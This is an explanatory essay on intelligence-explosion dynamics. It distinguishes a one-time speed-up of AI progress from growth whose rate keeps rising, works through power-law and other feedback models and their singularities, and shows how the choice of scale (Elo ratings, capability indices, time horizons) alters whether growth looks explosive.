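# Would an intelligence explosion become more explosive or only faster? How explosive growth is defined and measured

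## Faster growth and growth that keeps speeding up

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, each system helps to build a better one, and machine ability rises far above the human level in a short time. Some people who expect one expect progress to be much faster than it is today, while others expect it to keep speeding up without settling at any new speed. People can easily confuse the two because the word "explosion" suits both, and the argument that made the word famous leaves open which would happen.

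That argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human beings far behind. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century.

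The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument leaves a step implicit, which is that the second machine has to design a third, the third a fourth, and so on. Good also didn't say how much better each machine would be than its maker, or how long it would take to build. Suppose human designers rate 100 on some scale of design ability and the first ultraintelligent machine rates 200. Its successors might rate 250, 275, and 287.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine in that series designs a better machine and easily surpasses human designers, yet the series never reaches 300. Or each machine might be twice as good as its maker, giving 200, 400, 800, and so on. The multiple might itself grow, from a doubling to a tripling to a quadrupling. Good's premises hold in all of these cases, whether each machine takes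 a week or thirty years to build.

Good had used the word earlier, with a different emphasis each time. In a 1958 lecture, which IBM printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he stressed abruptness. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be much use until it came near a "critical size", and that the world would therefore pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) applies the word to science, with medicine making giant strides every month. There he did define "explosive", in an endnote, as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition depends only on speed, so a science that jumped to a hundred times its old pace and then stayed there would meet it.

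### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 50% a year reaches 150 after one year, then 225, 338 and 506 over the next three. The 50% is its growth rate, which is the increase over a year as a proportion of the quantity at the start of that year. The yearly gains get bigger, from 50 in the first year to 169 in the fourth, but the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, also stays the same, at about 1.7 years whether the quantity starts at 100 or 100,000. Growth with a constant growth rate is called exponential growth.

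Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means little more than "very fast". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calculates how long machine intelligence would take to increase a thousandfold at different exponential rates. It would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if it doubled every two years. Thorstad notes that most writers on the subject have had something faster in mind.

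He also separates two meanings of growth. In relative terms, a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4, since both are doublings. In absolute terms, a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms because the yearly gain keeps getting larger, but its relative rate, which is what "growth rate" usually means, stays constant. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an exponential chart shows progress speeding up, and both can be right in their own terms.

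Measuring the growth rate of AI requires a quantity to track, and two measures are common. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A steeper slope on the index indicates faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method behind the index and presents it partly as a way to detect rapid accelerations.

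The other measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can run unattended.

METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days from 2023 on. The first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and the second by nearly 7.

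### Two ways for AI to accelerate AI

The feedback in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. For example, an AI might write the code for its successor or find a cheaper way to train it. Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do for the term to apply. Ord uses it very broadly, covering cases where humans still do nearly everything and cases where the AI does it all. He also applies it whatever the outcome, whether the gains explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out. Under his usage, evidence that AI is helping to build AI does not settle what kind of growth will follow.

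Suppose A(t) is the level AI would reach at time t if people did all the research. In Ord's example of a speed-up, AI assistance turns A(t) into A(10t), so a decade of human-only progress happens every year. If the human-only curve was the 50% exponential above, the quantity now grows about 58-fold each year (ten years of 50% growth, compounded). Its doubling time drops from 1.7 years to about 62 days and then stays constant.

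A tenfold speedup compresses the curve in time but doesn't otherwise change it. If human-only progress would have flattened out after thirty years, the faster version flattens out after three. If it would have followed a straight line, the faster version is also a straight line, ten times as steep. If g(t) is the instantaneous growth rate of A at time t, then the growth rate of A(10t) is 10 × g(10t). For an exponential, g is constant, so the growth rate rises tenfold once and then stays constant.

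The other possibility is that the growth rate keeps rising. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would multiply about 310 times in a year, compared with roughly three times at a steady 10%. Doubling would take a little over seven months at the first month's rate, but only one month at the tenth month's rate. Speeding up an exponential by a constant factor can't match this for long, because its growth rate would be higher but still constant. In some models of rising growth, the measure reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth, but a growth rate can rise forever without this happening.

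All three cases in the table below start at 100. In the first, the quantity grows by 50% a year. In the second, it follows the same curve at twice the speed. In the third, the growth rate is 50% in the first year and rises by 25 percentage points each year after that.

| Years elapsed | Steady 50% a year | Same curve, twice as fast | Rising growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 225 | 150 |
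| 2 | 225 | 506 | 263 |
| 4 | 506 | 2,563 | 1,181 |
| 6 | 1,139 | 12,975 | 8,121 |
| 8 | 2,563 | 65,684 | 79,181 |

The sped-up curve reaches in four years the level that the steady curve reaches in eight. The rising curve trails the sped-up one for seven years and passes it in the eighth. If the speed-up were larger, or the growth rate rose more gently, the rising curve would take much longer to pass it. So a curve that is more explosive in shape need not be further along at any date that people now alive care about.

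Ord closes by remarking that a change from A(t) to A(10t) would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion even if the shape of the curve never changed. Most of the dangers he lists are about relative pace. AI capability could outrun safety research, a company's deliberations, or society's ability to understand events and respond to them. Larger jumps between released models would leave less chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. A leading developer would also pull further ahead of its rivals. At ten times the speed, a competitor three months behind would be behind by what was previously thirty months of progress. In the 50% example, the leader's level would then be nearly three times its competitor's, rather than 11% higher.

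The remark assumes that the things meant to keep AI safe do not also speed up tenfold. Some technical safety research might speed up that much, but legislatures seem less likely to.

Literal explosions support Ord's point. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round. The neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000 times over fourteen doublings, until the team shut the reaction down. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately (prompt neutrons) had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would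 have taken 1.4 seconds. Both curves are exponentials with constant doubling times, but the second is 1,200 times as fast, too fast for anyone to control by hand. Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk, says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy, and it does not show how AI will behave, but it does show that a process can be arbitrarily violent without any rise in its growth rate.

Yudkowsky also insists that the intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speed-up, but he distinguishes them by what drives the growth. His example of a speed-up is the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy that runs on software copies of human brains and doubles within months. Yudkowsky sets it apart because nobody in that economy is smarter than a human or invents anyone who is. This distinction doesn't determine whether the growth rate rises, since smarter-than-human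 designers might still produce a steady exponential, and human-level ones might produce a rising growth rate for a time.

Even if speed alone can do the damage, the shape of the curve matters a good deal for planning. When growth has a constant doubling time of 62 days, a developer or government that has measured it knows roughly when the next doubling is due and can try to finish its testing before then. When the growth rate keeps rising, the last measured doubling time always overstates how long the next doubling will take, so a developer or government relying on it will have less time than it planned for.

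Faster growth and growth that keeps speeding up are hard to tell apart at the beginning. Even if growth only becomes faster, its rate has to climb from the old level to the new one as AI takes on a larger share of research. During that climb, the data look just like the early stage of growth that keeps speeding up. Yudkowsky sketches a scenario like this, called "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually moves the world economy to a higher rate of growth.

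Present-day evidence has the same ambiguity. In November, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, a figure from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Because the figure compares only two periods, it is consistent with a company that has moved to double speed and will stay there, or one that will be at four times the old speed a year from now. The shorter doubling time of the METR horizon since 2023 is also consistent with both.

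The dispute therefore involves three separate questions: what counts as explosive growth, whether the growth rate of AI capability will keep rising, and whether explosive growth has already begun. Someone using Good's 1962 definition could say that it has begun, based on speed alone, and still expect the growth rate to level off. Someone who calls growth explosive only if its rate never stops rising could accept every measurement of the current pace and say that nothing explosive has happened yet.

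## Kinds of growth, from exponential to infinite in finite time

A common way to model AI improving AI is a single equation, which ties the pace of improvement to the level that AI has already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is its pace of growth (how much A gains per unit of time), and k is a constant. The power p is the feedback exponent, which Ord writes as r. Doubling A multiplies the pace by 2^p, so the pace doubles if p is 1, quadruples if p is 2, rises by about 41% if p is ½, and stays the same if p is 0.

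Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. When p is 1, the growth rate is the constant k, so growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. The table gives the length of the first three doublings when A starts at 1 and k is 0.5.

| p | A at time t | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
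|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 + 0.5t | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| ½ (quadratic) | (1 + 0.25t)² | 1.66 | 2.34 | 3.31 |
| 1 (exponential) | e^(0.5t) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 (hyperbolic) | 1/(1 − 0.5t) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When p = 2, A reaches 2 at t = 1, 4 at t = 1.5 and 8 at t = 1.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, so infinitely many doublings happen before t = 2. At t = 2 the formula divides by zero and A is infinite. Mathematicians call this point a singularity, and they call the vertical line at t = 2, which the curve approaches, an asymptote. The curve is a hyperbola, which is why this kind of growth is called "hyperbolic".

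Any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive its date for the case where k is 1. For other values of k, the date is 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting level. The singularity can be a long way off. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solves the equation for exponents just above 1. With p at 1.01, and with A and k both starting at 1, the singularity comes at t = 100. By t = 10, A has grown about 37,600-fold, compared with 22,000-fold for a pure exponential, and its growth rate has risen from 1 to 1.11. With noisy data, this curve would be easy to mistake for an exponential.

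Raising the constant k makes growth faster without making it more explosive, because p sets the shape of the curve. Multiplying k by ten turns the solution A(t) into A(10t), which is the tenfold speed-up in Ord's example. The hyperbola in the table would then become infinite at t = 0.2 instead of t = 2, but each doubling would still take half as long as the one before.

A fast exponential can stay ahead of a slow hyperbola for almost the whole run. An exponential with a growth rate of 5 multiplies A by e^5, or about 148, in each unit of time. If it starts at 1 alongside the hyperbola in the table, it reaches about 148 at t = 1, when the hyperbola is at 2. The hyperbola's growth rate reaches 5 at t = 1.8, but the hyperbola is then at 10 and the exponential at about 8,100. The hyperbola overtakes at about t = 1.9999, when both are near 22,000. If the unit of time is a year, that is 48 minutes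 before the hyperbola becomes infinite. The exponential would be much more alarming to someone who wanted to know how soon AI would be a hundred times better, because it gets there in eleven months, while the hyperbola takes almost two years.

### Rising growth rates without a singularity

In the power-law equation, growth that is faster than exponential always has a singularity. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces kA^p with a general function of A,

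dA/dt = f(A)

and works out separately what makes growth super-exponential and what makes it infinite.

Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. This requires the growth rate f(A)/A to rise past every fixed number as A increases. Ord adds that f must be above zero at every level of A from the starting level up, since progress would stop at any level where f was zero.

To find out whether A becomes infinite, he adds up the time the climb takes. At level A, gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from the starting level A₀ therefore takes

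t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral converges (adds up to a finite number), A reaches infinity at that date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If the integral diverges, A stays finite at every date. For 0.5A² starting from 1, the integral is 2, which matches the table. Multiplying f by a constant makes growth faster or slower, but it doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, because it can't turn a convergent integral into a divergent one or the reverse.

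The function A log A grows faster than A but fails the blow-up condition. If A starts at 2, going from 2 to 4 takes 0.69 units of time, from 4 to 8 takes 0.41, and from 8 to 16 takes 0.29. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but only about as fast as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. That series has no finite sum, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. The result is a double exponential, A = 2^(e^t), in which the exponent grows exponentially. A passes a million by t = 3 and 27 quadrillion by t = 4, and has 45 digits at t = 5.

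A growth rate of A log A is only slightly too slow to produce a singularity. Increasing it to A(log A)^1.01 is enough to make A infinite in finite time. As Moravec found, multiplying A log A by log(log A) instead gives triple exponential growth, still without a singularity, but raising the log(log A) factor to any power above 1 produces one.

Whether AI research could follow A log A is doubtful, though Ord describes a scenario in which it would. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another's work, then the pace of research is proportional to A log A. But Ord concedes that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated effort or a growing scarcity of good ideas would easily push growth out of it.

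The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed much the same formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He reasoned that a network becomes more valuable to each user as it grows, but only in proportion to the log of its size. He also found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. This second reason only weakly supports the formula, because a power law that stopped holding before knowledge became infinite would also be consistent with those limits.

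Kurzweil has another way to derive a double exponential, in which knowledge speeds up its own growth while the resources for computing grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, asks why those resources should be independent of knowledge. If better technology also made the economy richer and so paid for more computing, growth would again become infinite in finite time.

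Writers disagree about whether growth counts as an explosion if its rate rises without bound but stays finite at any moment. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion. They use "Type II" for growth that makes output infinite in finite time. Their example of Type I is an economy where machines do all the work of making goods and technology improves at a steady rate, so the growth rate of output rises exponentially. If machines take over all the work of producing ideas, the model gives Type II. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, use the same labels and list a permanent rise in the growth rate separately. Their example is the Industrial Revolution, which took global growth from near zero to a little over 2% a year. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), however, calls growth "non explosive" if it does not reach infinity in finite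 time, even when it is faster than any exponential.

Under Ord's series of monthly growth rates (10%, then 20%, then 30%), A always stays finite, as it does under double exponential growth. If the pattern continues, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would have more than 300 digits after ten years. Ord uses the series to warn readers of the economics-inspired models, where faster-than-exponential growth is always hyperbolic, not to take rising growth rates as a sign of a singularity.

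An analyst who assumed a hyperbola would have to keep postponing the predicted singularity. On a hyperbola, 1 divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. Rates of 10% and 20% in months 1 and 2 give 10 and 5, so the analyst would expect infinity in month 3. The rate in month 3 is 30% instead, and a line through the latest two values puts the singularity in month 5. A 40% rate in month 4 moves it to month 7. The predicted date moves two months later with each month that passes, even though growth is speeding up throughout.

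### Faster but less explosive

Even among curves that become infinite, a faster curve can be less "explosive", a word Ord uses here for how much of the growth comes in the final moments. He says that growth under A(log A)² is faster than any hyperbola but less explosive, and that growth under e^A is slower than any hyperbola but more explosive.

The next table compares the two with an ordinary hyperbola. All three curves start at 1 with a growth rate of 1, and all three become infinite at t = 1. (To make them start level, the first uses Moravec's variant, A(1 + log A)², and the third uses e^(A−1).)

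| Time | Log-squared, A(1 + log A)² | Hyperbola, A² | Exponential feedback, e^(A−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 8,103 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | about 10^43 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 0.9999 | over 10^4,342 | 10,000 | 10.2 |

The log-squared curve is ahead of the hyperbola throughout, and its climb is more spread out. It reaches a million with nearly 7% of the time left, while the hyperbola gets there with only a millionth left. The curve with exponential feedback has barely passed 10 when one ten-thousandth of the time remains, so its progress would look slow until almost the end, and nearly all of its climb to infinity happens after that point.

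The function with the strongest feedback, e^A, produces the slowest curve because the table sets the same singularity date for every function. At high levels e^A is so steep that the climb from there takes almost no time, so its curve can stay low for nearly the whole period and still reach the singularity with the others. If all the functions started from the same level without that adjustment, e^A would reach the singularity first.

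The e^A case comes from Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that every added unit of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people produce knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, knowledge follows the e^A equation. The same process is an ordinary hyperbola when measured by computer speed instead of knowledge, so the choice of scale matters here too. Sandberg reports that Moravec then tried weaker assumptions, because this one was probably far too optimistic, and that many of them still gave a singularity.

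### Measuring how explosive growth is

The current growth rate is the most obvious measure and the easiest to estimate. We can use it to answer Good's 1962 question of whether a science is moving far faster than any science before it. But it doesn't show how the growth rate will change, and it ranks the exponential with a rate of 5 above the hyperbola until t = 1.8, when only a tenth of the time before the hyperbola becomes infinite remains.

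The change in the growth rate separates an exponential from anything faster. But it is positive for a double exponential, for a hyperbola and for a temporary climb from one steady rate to another, so its sign can't tell them apart. Its size depends on the curve's speed as well as its shape, since running the same curve ten times as fast makes its growth rate change a hundred times as quickly.

The long history of the human economy shows how hard it is to rule out that temporary climb. Growth today is vastly faster than in the Stone Age, and some researchers have fitted a hyperbola to the record. Robin Hanson, as Sandberg reports, fitted two million years of estimated world output with three exponential modes, for hunting, farming and industry, and found that a hyperbola fitted worse. The modes had doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. On Hanson's account, the growth rate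 jumped twice and was roughly constant within each mode, so speed-ups alone raised it by several orders of magnitude. His estimates for the distant past are necessarily rough, but the hyperbola depends on the same kind of estimates.

The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is a better guide to the shape of growth. Under the power law this ratio is 2^(1−p), so each doubling takes half as long as the last when p is 2 and a quarter as long when p is 3. The constant k doesn't affect it. If the ratio always stays below some fixed number less than 1, the doubling times have a finite sum and there is a singularity. If the ratio drifts up towards 1, there may or may not be a singularity. Starting from 2, the twenty-first doubling takes about 95% as long as the twentieth under A log A, and about 91% as long under A(log A)². Only the second curve has a singularity, and no existing measure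 of AI progress is precise enough to tell 95% from 91%. A doubling time also combines how much each round of improvement adds with how long the round takes, which matters in models that treat improvement as a series of separate rounds.

The feedback exponent p also describes shape independently of speed, so a process with an exponent of 2 but a tiny k could show no noticeable growth for a thousand years. Outside the power-law equation no single exponent applies, but the elasticity of f is a local equivalent. It is the percentage change in the pace when A rises by 1%. Under A log A the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 at every level and about 1.07 when A is one million. Yet growth never becomes infinite, as it would under a power law with a constant exponent of 1.07. Ord therefore treats an elasticity above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion, because the blow-up condition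 depends on f at every level up to infinity and measurements cover only a short stretch. He suggests also watching how the elasticity changes. For AI research, estimates of the exponent are also uncertain.

The date of the asymptote has the opposite weakness, since it combines the starting level, the speed and the exponent into one number. Sandberg gives figures for a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, in which machines with near-human ability join the community of computer scientists. The singularity comes between four and five years after the machines arrive at one level of spending on AI, and more than 21 years after at a hundredth of that level. In both cases the number of researchers eventually follows a hyperbola with the same exponent, so the date shows how soon the process would end but little about its shape. Exponentials and double exponentials have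 no such date, however fast they grow.

A predicted date also looks more exact than it is. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates and announced that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called the date a joke and pointed out that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, which extends the prediction to 2032.

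The failure was clear much sooner from doubling times. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that under the formula it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. She finds that the formula held only until the 1990s, while Sandberg dates the break to 1970.

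Ord compares e^A with a hyperbola by how much of the growth comes at the end. One way to measure this is to take the share of the total time that remains when A reaches a stated level. The 7% and the millionth in the example above are shares of this kind. The measure shows how little warning a process would give, but it doesn't depend on how long the whole process lasts, so a hyperbola that takes a million years scores the same as one that takes a week. Nobody can observe it until the process is nearly over, and it depends most on the last part of the curve, where the model is least likely to be true.

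### What a singularity in a model means

Ord writes that he isn't sure anyone working on these models believes capability will literally become infinite. Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a point beyond which prediction fails. One was infinite progress in finite time, which he said "few, if any" people thought plausible. He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined infinite information at the end of a collapsing universe.

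Some economists have gone further and rejected any equation that leads to infinity. Sandberg quotes a growth-theory paper that follows Robert Solow in ruling out infinite knowledge in finite time. The paper also rules out knowledge starting from nothing at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 breaks the first rule, and an exponent below 1 breaks the second because the curve runs back to zero at a definite date. That leaves only an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth. Sandberg replies that this argument requires the equation to hold for all time, which nobody should ask of a simplified model of a complicated process. Newton's theory of gravity also has singularities, and physicists take them as marking the limits of where the theory applies.

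Exponential models have the same limitation. Bacteria in a dish grow exponentially until they run short of food, and then their numbers level off along an S-shaped curve. The exponential still describes the first few hours well. Ord argues that a hyperbola could likewise fit AI progress closely until progress nears some ceiling. If the ceiling were high, the hyperbola might hold for a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability.

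If the example with the singularity at t = 2 years had a hard ceiling at a million times the starting level, the hyperbola would reach it about a minute before the two years were up. The ceiling would remove infinity from the model but change almost nothing that anyone cared about.

Limits on speed would matter long before growth came near the ceiling. When that hyperbola reaches 64 times its starting level, the next doubling is due in less than six days, and at 1,000 times, in under nine hours. If developers can't design, train and test a better system that quickly, AI will fall below the curve at that point. If there is a shortest possible doubling time, growth would settle into a very fast exponential, which is again a speed-up. Ord shows that a singularity is impossible if improvement comes in rounds that cannot get shorter than some fixed length.

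A singularity in a model is therefore best read as a date by which something the equation leaves out must take over. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, say that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". That is a reasonable reading when the equation has fitted well up to the present, but it leaves open whether the new regime will be a levelling-off, a steady exponential or a collapse.

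Von Foerster seems to have read his own equation this way. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues from the discussion in the 1960 paper that von Foerster never expected an infinite population and thought social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for human numbers.

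## How the choice of scale changes the answer

Von Foerster's equation described population, which has an obvious unit because we can count people. Intelligence has no such unit, and Ord gives two reasons in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is. AI researchers mostly measure capability, such as the share of a set of tasks a system can do, while the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. The second reason, which Ord thinks gets much less attention, is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't determine how far apart they are.

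Suppose a company releases three systems a year apart, each plainly better than the last. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 would make its progress linear. Scores of 10, 20 and 40 would make it exponential, and 10, 20 and 80 would make it faster than exponential. All three sets of scores put the systems in the same order.

Some scales don't have a meaningful zero. The two models that anchor the Epoch Capabilities Index have scores of 130 and 150, but 30 and 50 would have worked just as well. The higher score would then be 67% above the lower one instead of 15%. People can compare slopes on such an index, but percentage growth rates on it are meaningless.

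### Chess ratings

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to take 64% of the points from their games, with a draw worth half a win. In a January 2018 post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten noted that computer chess ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years. Over the same period, computing power and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially. Exponential inputs had therefore produced only linear gains in what he called the "natural measure" of skill.

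Felten suggested that designing better machines might be like this. If the pace of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T after time T. That is only slightly faster than linear growth, so Good's intelligence explosion would not happen.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found the same pattern in records from 1957 to 2019. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points.

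Ord objects to claims that chess programs have improved only linearly. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength in the Bradley-Terry statistical model. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so a player with twice its opponent's strength wins two games for each one it loses. A lead of 100 Elo points gives odds of 64 to 36, which corresponds to about 1.78 times the strength. On this scale, the yearly gain of 37.6 points means that chess programs improved exponentially, by 24% a year, and doubled their strength every 3.2 years.

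The choice of scale also changes the relation between computing power and skill. A tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies strength by about four, so strength rises roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. Thompson and colleagues contrast their result with the power laws that economists usually assume between inputs and outputs, but on this scale it is such a law, with diminishing returns.

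Felten's readers had raised the same objection within days, and he answered it in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that an exponentiated rating, which he named "ExpElo", would predict results exactly as well as Elo does, and that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one this way. He kept Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's player classes are spaced 200 Elo points apart. One reader, Sami Liedes, replied that only the ordering of players is real, so growth in any particular number isn't evidence of a general trend. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but he thought other tasks had a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images.

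Felten's reason for preferring Elo is fair if the question is how chess players think about skill. But an intelligence explosion depends on how much faster a better machine can design its successor. If that pace rises with the logarithm of computing, as Elo does, the result is Felten's T log T. If it rises with the 0.6 power of computing, as strength does, intelligence grows roughly as t^2.5, which is much faster but still slower than exponential. The cube of strength would rank chess programs equally well, but if the pace followed that measure, the exponent would be 1.8 and growth would lead to a singularity. Chess results can't show which of these applies to designing machines.

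### What changes and what survives

Multiplying a measure by a constant does not change how fast it doubles. In METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, but the two doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 and 207 days respectively.

Raising a measure to a power changes more. Suppose A follows the power-law equation dA/dt = kA^p, and a second researcher measures the same systems by B = A^m, where m is any positive number. Then

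dB/dt = mA^(m−1) × kA^p = mkA^(p+m−1)

and, because A = B^(1/m),

dB/dt = mkB^(1 + (p−1)/m)

So B also follows a power law, but its exponent is 1 + (p − 1)/m. If A has an exponent of 2, its square has an exponent of 1.5, its tenth power 1.1 and its square root 3. If A has an exponent of ½, the exponents on the same three scales are 0.75, 0.95 and 0. A large enough m brings the exponent arbitrarily close to 1, but can't move it from one side of 1 to the other, because dividing p − 1 by a positive number never changes its sign. An exponential therefore stays exponential on all these scales, although its growth rate is multiplied by m. The date of any singularity also stays the same, since B becomes infinite when A does.

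An exponent of 1.5 in one study and 3 in another could therefore describe the same AI systems improving on the same dates. The exponent can show which of two processes is more explosive only if the researchers measured both on the same scale. The ratio between successive doubling times also depends on the scale. When p is 2, each doubling of A takes half as long as the one before, but each doubling of A² takes 71% as long.

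Using ratios can avoid part of the problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with a technology level that "has no natural units". One elasticity in the model is how much a 1% rise in that level increases research output per unit of computing power. Another is how much the same rise slows further progress by using up the easier ideas. Replacing the technology level by its square would halve both elasticities, so data can't determine either one alone. Their ratio would stay the same, and Tadepalli builds his conditions for an explosion from such ratios.

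Taking logarithms does more damage. If B = log A, then

dB/dt = kA^(p−1) = ke^((p−1)B)

When p is 1, the right-hand side is k, so exponential growth becomes a straight line, as it does with Elo. If a measure grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm may not. In Ord's series of rising monthly growth rates, A grows as e^(0.05t²), and its logarithm is 0.05t², a quadratic curve whose growth rate falls. The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, whose growth rate is constant. So whether the growth rate of AI capability keeps rising can depend on whether someone plots a measure or its logarithm.

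A singularity in A is also a singularity in B. When p is 2, the equation for B is dB/dt = ke^B, which is the exponential feedback in Moravec's first model, and B becomes infinite on the same date as A. Ord explains that, in general, when a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. The dividing line for singular growth is also in the same place on both scales, just above A log A and the longer products of that kind.

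This is of limited practical help, because the property that survives a change of scale belongs to the far end of an idealised curve. The rising growth rates that people might observe can disappear when the scale changes.

The size of a speed-up doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If AI assistance makes each new system arrive in a tenth of the time it would otherwise have taken, then capability A(t) becomes A(10t), its square becomes the square of A(10t), and its logarithm becomes log A(10t). The claim is about dates, so checking it requires only a ranking of the systems and an estimate of when people working alone would have built them. That estimate is hard to make, but it doesn't require a unit of intelligence. The same approach could define growth that keeps speeding up. If a year of AI-assisted research produced two years of human-only progress, the next year four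 and the one after eight, progress would be accelerating relative to human research on any scale of capability.

### Measures that can reach infinity without incident

Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A, its square and its logarithm are all similar. Some natural pairs are not, such as a chess program's rating and the average number of moves it makes between mistakes. Felten pointed out that every chess position has at least one best move, so there is a rating that no player can exceed, which research he cited put at around 3600. A program that errs on 1% of its moves averages 100 moves per mistake, one that errs on 0.1% averages 1,000, and a perfect one never errs. As a program approached perfect play, its rating would level off near 3600 while its moves per mistake grew without bound.

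Ord makes the point with mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it fails. Suppose that A in the earlier example, with p = 2 and k = 0.5, is the average number of tasks per failure. The failure rate is then 1/A, and reliability, the share of tasks the system gets right, is 1 − 1/A.

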